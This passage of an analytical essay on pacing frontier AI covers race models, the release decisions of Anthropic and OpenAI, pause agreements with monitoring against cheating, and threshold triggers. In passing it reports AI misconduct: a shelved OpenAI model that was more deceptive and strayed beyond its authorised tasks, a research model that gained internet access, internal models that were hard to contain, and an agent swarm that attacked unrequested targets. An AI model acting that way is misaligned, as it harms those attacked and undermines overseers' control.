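The last column of the table assumes that both countries complete their takeoffs. Catastrophe is then almost certain if they race, so slowing late can hardly make things worse. The ceiling leaves the risk at 99 percent, and the lag lowers it slightly, to 97 percent. The ranking of the floors also changes. The stricter version, with 0.85 percent for capability research, becomes the best rule in the table because the rival advances more slowly and has more time for its own safety research.

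When Gan tests floors that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, the global risk depends heavily on the rival's safety research. The risk is 90 percent if the rival learns at half the leader's usual rate, 51 percent if it matches that rate, and 35 percent if it keeps its own slower programme but also adopts half of what the leader learns. This is an argument for the AI Futures Project's requirement to publish safety research, provided that publication does not also reveal too much about capabilities.

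People who are unsure which assumption is right can calculate the probability at which their choice would change. If the first country to finish has at least a 42 percent chance of ending the danger everywhere, the floors that leave 5 percent for capability research are better than the stricter ones. The lag is better than doing nothing only if that chance is below about 20 percent. The ceiling is never clearly better than doing nothing, at least when the rival races and the ceiling is as loose as Gan's.

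### The conditions that decide the sign

The effect of the late rules depends most on whether the rival also holds back. Gan's ceiling lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival's AI poses no danger, for instance because China has adopted an effective limit of its own, but raises it by 17 if the rival races. Assuming that the first finisher ends the danger, the ceiling breaks even when the chance of a harmless rival is 63 percent. The lag lowers the risk by seven points in the first case and raises it by seven in the second, so it breaks even at 50 percent. Someone who expects a treaty soon can reasonably support either rule, but someone who expects China to race should prefer early slowing or insist that the limit loosen before China catches up.

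Whether a cap on the size or capability of models helps also depends on how it ends. It is more likely to help if regulators raise the cap in steps, have some control over the supply of chips, and can stop labs from all scaling up at once. A cap that simply expires may return the world to the same race with more competitors and more compute.

These beliefs matter much less when judging a trigger, because a trigger has so little effect on timelines, takeoff speed and the number of competitors. Whether it does more good than harm depends mostly on whether it improves security and gives governments warning that they act on. If it does neither, it delays progress by a few days and perhaps drives out some startups.

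The AI Futures Project recommends testing now, before anyone agrees on a larger slowdown, a requirement that labs use 5 to 20 percent of their compute for published safety research. Gan's version sets the share at 25 percent and takes it from compute that would otherwise serve customers. This gives up none of the lead, so it avoids the trade-off that makes the late rules so risky. Gan's version would help less if labs responded by racing harder, and it leaves the global risk at 99 percent if the first country to finish cannot end the danger from its rival's AI.

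## Assessing a product launch by a safety-focused lab

Until a law limits their pace, labs decide for themselves when to release a model. Suppose a lab founded to make AI safer has trained a model that is better than anything on the market. It can launch the model now, wait until a rival has something similar, or keep it for internal use.

A successful launch attracts investment and alarms rivals, which shortens timelines. It may make takeoff less abrupt for everyone outside the labs, because people get used to new capabilities in stages. It also strengthens a competitor at the frontier. Sales can pay for safety research, and a lab with a leading product has more say in laws and industry norms.

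A lab can train a model without launching it and still use it to build the next one, so holding back a product does not by itself slow research. Anthropic is a useful test case because it has delayed, launched and restricted models at different times.

### Why Anthropic works at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need frontier models because the most serious problems may appear only in AI near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. If AI turns out to be very dangerous, they will need evidence from large models to convince others.

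The document accepts that this creates a difficult trade-off. Working at the frontier may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but a lab that stays far behind can study only outdated systems. Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

These are reasons to train frontier models, but not to sell them. The main reason to sell them is to cover training costs that few donors could pay. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in TIME, Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. Amodei expected the next generation of frontier models to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the one after that.

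The other reason is influence. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. If a careful lab can succeed commercially, its rivals may have to compete on safety too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, when it had about 50 employees. That summer Amodei decided not to release it, fearing it would set off a race, and Anthropic used it for safety research instead. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red" (Goldman, 2025). Grant and Metz reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous teams to respond.

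Anthropic said it began deploying Claude in early 2023 because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. In the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked what the launch would do except intensify the race, and said Anthropic should be explicit if the purpose was to fund safety research. Another recalled that a limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, and a month before Google invested $300 million. The timing suggests that money mattered, but it does not show that Anthropic would otherwise have waited longer.

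Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was not clear-cut. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and a race began anyway.

Delaying Claude's launch may have achieved something even though a race began, because an earlier launch might have started the race sooner. Suppose that Claude would have set off the same race three months before ChatGPT did, and that the race made research 10 percent faster. Those three extra months of faster research would have brought later milestones forward by about eight days, or by about a month if the race made research 50 percent faster. So even if Claude would have had the same impact as ChatGPT, holding it back probably had only a small effect on timelines.

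The effect may have been smaller still, because even an unreleased model could put pressure on rivals. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, Amodei said a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. He called the decision a "one-time overhang", meaning Anthropic briefly had a lead it chose not to use.

The delay also helped Anthropic's reputation, because many people working on AI safety saw it as a sign that the company would put safety before money. Outsiders cannot easily check a lab's intentions, so giving up a valuable launch is better evidence than a statement of principles. But it is evidence about a 50-person startup in 2022. When Claude 3 came out in March 2024, it was by some measures the most capable public model, so Anthropic could no longer say that it was only releasing what others already had.

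### How much ChatGPT shortened timelines

Safety work can make a product possible. ChatGPT relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning stronger AI.

In early 2023, Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defended that research. Christiano guessed that his part in RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He argued that others would have developed RLHF eventually, and that simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. In return for the speedup, researchers could build more ambitious alignment methods on RLHF and study its failures in real systems.

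A critic in the comments replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT commercially viable, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, 2 to 5 percent, but thought it would bring AGI forward by only a week or two. Counting other effects as well, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that money attracted by ChatGPT was more likely to go directly into building AGI and that there was some chance of a much larger effect on the race.

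The earlier formula for research speed gives roughly Christiano's figures. If investment rose by 2 to 5 percent, all of it went into compute, and β was 0.5, research would go 1 to 2.5 percent faster. Over four years, that would save about two to five weeks. A launch that raised investment for only one year would save about a week or less.

The two also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. The critic argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and had apparently launched without RLHF, suggested the simpler methods were not good enough for a commercial product. But the claim about Bing's training was a guess, and one product could have failed for other reasons.

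Neither estimate shows what would have happened without ChatGPT. Another company might soon have launched something similar. In The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said no lab was more than two to six months ahead of any other. Researchers moved between companies and often published their findings, and Anthropic already had Claude. If another chatbot would have set off the same boom within six months, ChatGPT cannot have brought AGI forward by more than about six months. The effect was probably much smaller, because research was already advancing.

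LeCun's estimate shows how quickly others could have launched, but they might have chosen to wait. Google had an incentive to do so because people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on the advertisements beside search results. Without a rival's product to worry about, Google might have held back even after it was technically ready to launch.

### Whether early releases make takeoff smoother

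Christiano also argued that making AI less useful would create an overhang. People would underestimate AI for longer, and investment and public attention would then rise more abruptly. He thought most effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems closer to the dangerous ones, so slowing progress in 2018, when little such work was under way, helped less than slowing it later would.

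Perrigo writes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to a danger that had worried Amodei for years, and Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023. Anyone who thinks governments act only once they can see a technology working should count this attention as a benefit of launching.

A product that prepares the public for takeoff does not necessarily make takeoff slower. Takeoff speed depends mainly on how quickly AI improves inside the labs. Serving customers takes compute that the lab could otherwise use for research, but the revenue pays for more compute later.

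Gan's takeoff model gives a rough estimate of the first effect. If a lab at full speed stopped serving customers and moved the freed compute into capability research, takeoff would shorten from 18 months to 14.6. Keeping models internal could therefore make takeoff faster as well as less visible, at least for a lab with enough money to do without customers. If the lab moved the compute into safety research instead, takeoff would be no faster and the models would probably be safer.

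### The release decisions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model Firefox's developers used to fix so many bugs, only to selected partners. A restricted release like this, which falls between launching a model and withholding it, lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. It brings in less money than a full launch but still shows rivals what is possible.

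The benefit of giving defenders a head start depends on how quickly they work and how soon others catch up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over its small, weakly defended test network. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest test network, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). So the defenders' head start lasted less than eight months, and when it ended most of the reported flaws were not yet marked as fixed.

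In September, OpenAI instead shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision shows that a leading lab can reject a finished model even in a close race. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its next product was delayed by only about a month. A decision that made a lab lose its place at the frontier would be stronger evidence of its priorities.

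By November the debate had moved on to whether labs should release their strongest models at all. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could do so safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

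Recent events support Anthropic's reply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused its most advanced training for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. An internal model can also help build its successor, and Amodei says AI's growing role in AI research has been the main cause of faster progress since the summer. A lab that stops releasing models but keeps using them for research therefore gives up revenue and public scrutiny without slowing takeoff. Keeping a model internal does prevent customers from misusing it and gives rivals less to copy. To reduce the danger from the model itself, the lab would also have to limit how its own researchers use it.

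### What economic models predict about one lab's caution

Three models deal with whether a cautious lab can improve a race. Each covers part of the decision to launch a product, though none is about product launches specifically.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some markets. The entrant, a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed, offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). In the same model, a private firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should also make its rivals slow down.

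This result supports a safety-focused lab only if the lab resembles the public entrant. In the model, an ordinary extra firm makes the race faster and more dangerous, so a newcomer helps only if its caution outweighs that effect. A government project can survive without winning customers, whereas Anthropic has to raise billions of dollars from investors. Anthropic's caution is more credible because it is a public benefit corporation and because a trust whose members own no shares can appoint some of its directors, but neither arrangement removes its need for money.

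Gan is less optimistic about how rivals respond. In the earlier race, three equal labs compete for a commercial prize. If one lab holds its research share at the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent.

| One lab's research share | Its rivals' share | Risk if only that lab holds back | Risk if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
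| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |

Even an almost complete stop by one lab reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own slowdown. The risk would still fall to about 61 percent if the rivals did not react, so their response accounts for only four percentage points of the 18-point reduction. Rivals might speed up slightly in response to a small slowdown if the prize is less than three times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins.

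Gan's result is about slowing research, not withholding products, and customer revenue does not affect the labs' choices in the model. A lab that withheld a product but kept researching at full speed would not get even the limited benefit in the table. The model also leaves out what a cautious lab might achieve by persuading governments to adopt a common rule, which is a large part of Anthropic's case.

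Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens to mutual restraint when firms cannot see each other's latest models. If a new model stays hidden for some months before deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too, and a longer delay makes this more tempting.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 3 percent a month, while its rival's progress lowers them by 2 percent. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities could, and that the firms discount future profits by 2 percent a month. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula to show how long firms could keep models hidden before mutual restraint broke down.

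| Hazard while capabilities are ahead of safety research | Longest delay that allows mutual restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent a month or less | None, because both firms prefer to race |
| 0.55 percent | 3 months |
| 0.6 percent | 7 months |
| 0.7 percent | 14 months |
| 1.5 percent or more | Any length |

In this version of the model, racing is an equilibrium no matter how long labs keep their AI models internal, so restraint is never guaranteed. At moderate levels of danger, keeping AI models internal for longer can rule restraint out.

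In the model, only deployed systems create profit or danger. If internal models are dangerous too, as the 2026 incidents suggest, a firm that races in secret endangers itself sooner, so it has less reason to do so. Secrecy then undermines restraint less, but the public faces a danger it cannot see.

The problem in this model is secrecy, so a lab does not have to launch a product to solve it. It could keep an AI system internal and let outsiders report how capable the system is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators, such as staff from METR, to follow a lab's internal progress. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access similar to that of its employees. If other labs did the same, keeping a dangerous system off the market would harm the prospects for mutual restraint less.

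### The case against launching

Critics argue that a safety-focused lab adds to the race it warns about. Fortune describes Anthropic as one of the leading rivals to OpenAI and Google. When Altman sounded an alarm inside OpenAI in December 2025, he was responding mainly to Google's Gemini 3, but Goldman also mentions growing competition from Anthropic and Meta. A lab that only studied its models would have put less pressure on OpenAI.

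Competition can also change the lab's own safety commitments. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned that such voluntary commitments could give way to the profit motive. In 2026 Anthropic amended a core principle of its safety policy as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

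Another weakness of the argument that somebody else would have launched anyway is that every lab can use it. If three labs each launch because they expect the other two to, each can truthfully say that its own decision made little difference, even though together they have made the race faster.

### The case for launching

Defenders reply that if careful developers leave the frontier, the race will continue without them. The remaining labs would have the customers, the most informative models and the attention of governments. Anthropic's withdrawal would ease the competitive pressure on OpenAI, but OpenAI would not have to use the extra time for safety.

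Being at the frontier may also make a lab's warnings more persuasive. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that if alignment proved nearly impossible, Anthropic should gather very strong evidence and take it to governments, but that such a warning would not yet be credible. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the frontier, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon voiced support.

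A small research institute probably wouldn't have gotten that response. Still, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed their open letter in July, and the incident alarmed people across the industry, so the other leaders might have supported pacing without Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's safety policy is a clearer example of influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar ones. Perrigo reports that Amodei hoped such policies would eventually lead to binding regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI is moving much faster than political institutions. If Anthropic's influence helps produce a law that slows every lab, the benefit could be far larger than the harm from its launches, but the benefit is much smaller if the only result is voluntary policies that labs amend under pressure.

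### The facts that decide the sign

The speedup a launch gives rivals is its easiest effect to estimate in numbers, though not the easiest to measure. If losing a month before takeoff adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier illustration, Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT implies up to about 0.3 points of added risk, and the critic's implies 0.6 to 1.1 points. ChatGPT's effect is probably near the top of the range for any single product, because it created a market. A somewhat better model in a crowded market should have less effect, unless it reveals a new method or persuades investors that progress is faster than they thought.

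That downside is smaller if another firm would soon have launched a similar product. The best evidence is how close rivals were at the time, including whether they had a finished model and a commercial reason to release it. A lab that is two months ahead can delay the market's reaction by about two months by not launching, while one with a unique capability might delay it for much longer. Holding back therefore achieves the most when the lab has a large lead that its rivals don't know about, which is also when launching is most profitable.

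How the lab spends the revenue could matter more than either effect. In Gan's model, if all three labs doubled the share of compute they use for safety research from 5 to 10 percent, the risk would fall by 7.5 points, even though the labs would race faster. If a launch adds 1.1 points of risk by shortening timelines and another point by strengthening a competitor, its revenue and influence would have to achieve 28 percent of that safety gain to offset the added risk. If shorter timelines add only 0.3 points and the extra competitor does no harm, 4 percent would be enough.

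A lab does not reach either figure just by earning more. In Gan's model, labs at full speed use ten times as much compute for capability research as for safety research, so a lab that divided its extra revenue the same way would mainly be funding capability research. Launching is easier to justify if the lab spends much more of the money on safety than its rivals would have, publishes safety results they can use, and wins rules that also bind them. Outsiders could judge this better if labs disclosed how they divide their compute and let embedded evaluators check what they disclose.

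## Redesigning a measure whose net effect is unclear

When reasonable people's weights fall on both sides of the break-even value, arguing further may not settle whether a measure helps, and it can be easier to change the measure. The hypothetical rule from earlier delays AI by 12 months, shortens takeoff by six months and adds two competitors. People who think alignment requires care expected it to raise catastrophe risk by 3.2 points, while those who mainly fear that someone will seize power expected a 4.4-point reduction. The table keeps both groups' weights and changes the rule.

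| Version of the rule | Alignment takes care | People seizing power is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +3.2 points | −4.4 points |
| Safety research makes each month of delay worth 0.5 points instead of 0.3 | +0.8 | −6.8 |
| A limit on compute growth keeps takeoff at its original length | −1.6 | −5.6 |
| Both rivals accept the rule, so neither catches up | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| The rule lasts six months and ends before rivals catch up | +0.6 | −1.2 |
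| Safety research and a limit on compute growth | −4.0 | −8.0 |

Limiting compute growth is the only single change that both groups would welcome, because it restores the six months of takeoff that the first group values. Binding the rivals helps the first group but gives the second group, which wants more competitors, less than the original rule did. A remedy therefore has to remove the effect that the rule's opponents object to. Each remedy also has drawbacks that the table leaves out.

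### Using the delay for safety research

A rule can require labs to do safety research while capability research is on hold. In a strict version that Gan studies, the lab puts all its compute into safety for some months and then goes through takeoff at the pace it would have had without the delay. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts takeoff a year late can keep its old pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If regulators hold the lab to the old pace, the delay no longer shortens takeoff.

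Gan asks whether any plan could keep the hazard below about 1 percent a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. This takes 17.2 months even if the lab uses all its compute for safety research. The lab has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff and a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

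If safety research is only just productive enough for the strict version of this remedy to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose all the value of the lab's services for two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. At the productivity Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and the five-year loss would be about 4 percent.

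### An agreement that gets harder to keep

A pause can last longer if it also binds the rival. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, such as the US and China, a 12-month pause leaves a 29 percent risk of catastrophe if only the leader stops and 27 percent if both do. But a leader that stops alone for more than a year loses its lead. If both countries stop, they can pause for two years, which lowers the risk to 7 percent, or for three, which lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger everywhere. If it doesn't, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79 percent risk.

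Either country could cheat during the pause. The visible gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to draw level with the halted leader. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

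Gan assigns each country a payoff for each outcome: 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. The agreement holds only if it meets two conditions.

- **Cheating must not pay.** A cheat gets 3.2 if it succeeds but falls back to 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. That gamble is no better than the 2.5 from honest cooperation if the chance of getting caught is at least 32 percent.
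- **Monitoring must be worth its price.** If inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an *m* above about 0.056.

The chance of catching a cheat within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). At the highest rate the countries will pay for, that chance reaches 32 percent when

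*w* = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / (1.5 / 27) ≈ 6.9 months

Compared with racing, successful cheating gains 2.2 and cooperation gains 1.5. After month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, the loss from adequate monitoring exceeds the gain from the agreement. By month 24, the loss would be 1.8 and the gain 1.5.

Even when both conditions hold, the agreement is fragile. A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a calculating government, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds about two-thirds of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90 percent would cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times the value of cooperation. Both countries also still race if each expects the other to.

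### What moves the date

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the rest.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
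| Follower's own research is about twice as fast, with less copying | 8.0 |

Matched safety research helps because it cuts the risk of a three-year joint pause, by about a third in Gan's simulation. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the payoffs raises the value of cooperation to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring. They then need only 5.4 months to catch a cheat. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

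Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the required time to about 3.4 months. The example stops applying at month 31.8, because the time left in the three-year pause is then less than a cheater would need to catch up.

Gan does not test a limit on compute growth, but the model implies that one would have a large effect. If compute stopped growing while both sides complied, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. If it grew half as fast, the catch-up time would not fall to 6.9 months until month 38, after the planned end of the pause. However, customers would get fewer new chips, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories as well as data centres. A limit would also conflict with the strict safety rule above, which relies on growing compute to free chips for safety research.

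Another way to avoid the problem is to plan a shorter pause. By Gan's figures, if a joint pause lasts no more than about 25 months, a country that cheats late would not have time to overtake before the scheduled restart. A two-year pause leaves a 7 percent risk, compared with 2.3 percent for a three-year pause, but the countries are more likely to complete it.

The dates deserve little confidence because Gan chose the payoffs, the price of monitoring and the three-year pause, and assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may hold only to month 12.4. The last row of the table matters too, because the compute figures discussed under export controls suggest that China's own research is about twice as fast as Gan assumes in the main example.

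Racing is also less dangerous under these payoffs than in Gan's own takeoff model. With the takeoff model's risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A lower risk does not solve this, because if a full-speed takeoff has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

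Cheaper monitoring helps in nearly all these cases, and governments can work on it before they agree about anything else. Governments also have to want an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump refused and China's president, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

### Preparing now and acting at a threshold

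Another remedy is to prepare a measure but use it only if a stated danger appears. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, August 2026) proposes that the government first work out which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would consider giving labs incentives to move staff and compute from that research to either serving customers and building applications, or making AI safer and society more resilient.

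Their example thresholds include an AI that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, an AI that designs a biological weapon people could make with cheap equipment, a series of misalignment incidents that together cause a certain amount of harm, and models that improve faster than a set rate. They do not think automated research justifies redirecting resources yet.

The plan avoids most of the drawbacks of a slowdown if the danger never appears. It also lets people with different forecasts agree, since someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development should expect no lab to cross the threshold. It helps less when people share a forecast but disagree about how much each effect matters. The two officials who both expected a halt to shorten takeoff by four months, for example, would have the same argument once a lab crossed the threshold.

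The effect of a halt also depends on how labs use the compute it frees. Using it to serve customers spreads the benefits of AI, but in Gan's takeoff model the halt reduces the risk far more if labs use that compute for safety research.

A threshold based on harm may be reached too late. Amodei points out that nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the economic damage was minimal. Yet he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. A threshold based on capability or speed would give more warning but also more false alarms.

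Suppose a pause would lower catastrophe risk by 6 percentage points if automated research turns out to be dangerous and raise it by 3 if it does not. Suppose also that the threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of safe ones. If the alarm comes early enough for the pause to work fully, waiting for it is better than pausing now unless the chance of danger is above 69 percent. If the alarm comes so late that half the benefit is lost, pausing now is better whenever that chance is above 43 percent.

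The response could also be stronger than a discussion. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, which would stop a model that reaches a certain capability from advancing or going on sale until its developer shows evidence of specific safety properties. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so the work could not continue just because the government was undecided. The AI Futures Project is now less keen on tying pacing to such evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He and his colleagues prefer caps on the compute that labs use for AI research.

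### Waiting until one power leads

A different view of timing is that a country should get well ahead before it slows down. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for it. On this view, slowing down without a secure lead lets an authoritarian rival write the rules.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the US has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. Unless a government states how large a lead it needs, it can always say that it isn't far enough ahead to stop.

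An August 2026 essay, *America First*, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the US could therefore pace AI development alone. Lifland thinks the US lead is far too short for that, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

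A lead can make the leader willing to pause while its rival still races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to pause or to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race. When one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races for a small chance of overtaking. Both pause only if their fear of losing control of AI is strong enough relative to what they would gain by winning. Persuading the rival of the danger may therefore do more to get both to pause than increasing the lead.

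In a more ambitious version of the argument, a country or coalition that can disarm everyone else has no competitor to fear, so it loses its main reason to hurry. It could stop at AI about as capable as top human experts and use it only to keep the peace and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Aligning AI for that limited job is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Someone can hold this view and still prefer an earlier pause, treating the point when one side gains military dominance as the last good moment to stop.

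The argument is much weaker as a reason not to pause earlier. The dominant power would have to get through takeoff first, and in Gan's model a race to that point has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A rival that expected to be dominated might attack. The AI that kept the peace would need enough military power that no government could switch it off, so people would have to trust it a great deal. The winners might also not want to stop after gaining enormous wealth and power by going fast.

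Dominance might also never arrive. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected that, unless something unforeseen happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse of civilisation or a single world government. Instead, it ended with several nuclear powers. Waiting for dominance makes most sense to someone who thinks takeoff is fairly safe and most of the danger comes after it.

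### Measures that only look moderate

Policymakers who cannot agree on a measure often settle for a smaller one. This reduces the possible harm but may not change whether the measure raises or lowers risk. If the invented rule delayed AI by six months, shortened takeoff by three months and added one competitor, the first group would expect it to raise risk by 1.6 points and the second would expect it to lower risk by 2.2. The groups would still disagree, though the effects they expect would be half as large. The six-month version in the earlier table does better by the first group's estimate only because it ends before any rival catches up.

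A measure's length can also be a poor guide to how much it slows AI progress. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training of its next model by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, if it kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

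Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks. The small measures may still be useful in other ways. Lifland thinks the wait is good practice for a longer one, and The Straits Times reports that the postponement helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

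The monthly risk ceiling and the lag on research models both raised the global risk in Gan's tests with a racing rival, although they too look moderate because they let labs advance quickly at first. Mild early effects are therefore not evidence that a measure is safe.

Measures that are good under most weights tend to have little direct effect on timelines, takeoff speed or the number of competitors, but to make later choices easier or better informed. Research on verification is the clearest example. Fist and colleagues describe several methods, such as electricity meters that show whether a data centre is training models, and spot checks that repeat a small part of its work. None is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. In Gan's example, success could add a year to an agreement. Incident reports and embedded evaluators also help people with very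 different fears.

Fist and colleagues give five tests for a "low-regret" measure. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, avoid penalising cautious labs and countries, and not create a regulator that is likely to be misused. These tests are sensible, but people can still disagree about which measures pass them. The 23 recommendations include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and whether those controls do more good than harm depends on whether the US would use a longer lead to slow down. Someone who expects the US to race would not call them low-regret.

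### When waiting for evidence does harm

When a measure's net effect is unclear, waiting for better evidence helps only if the evidence is likely to change the decision and arrives before the measure has lost much of its value. Waiting itself affects risk, because labs keep advancing and compute keeps growing.

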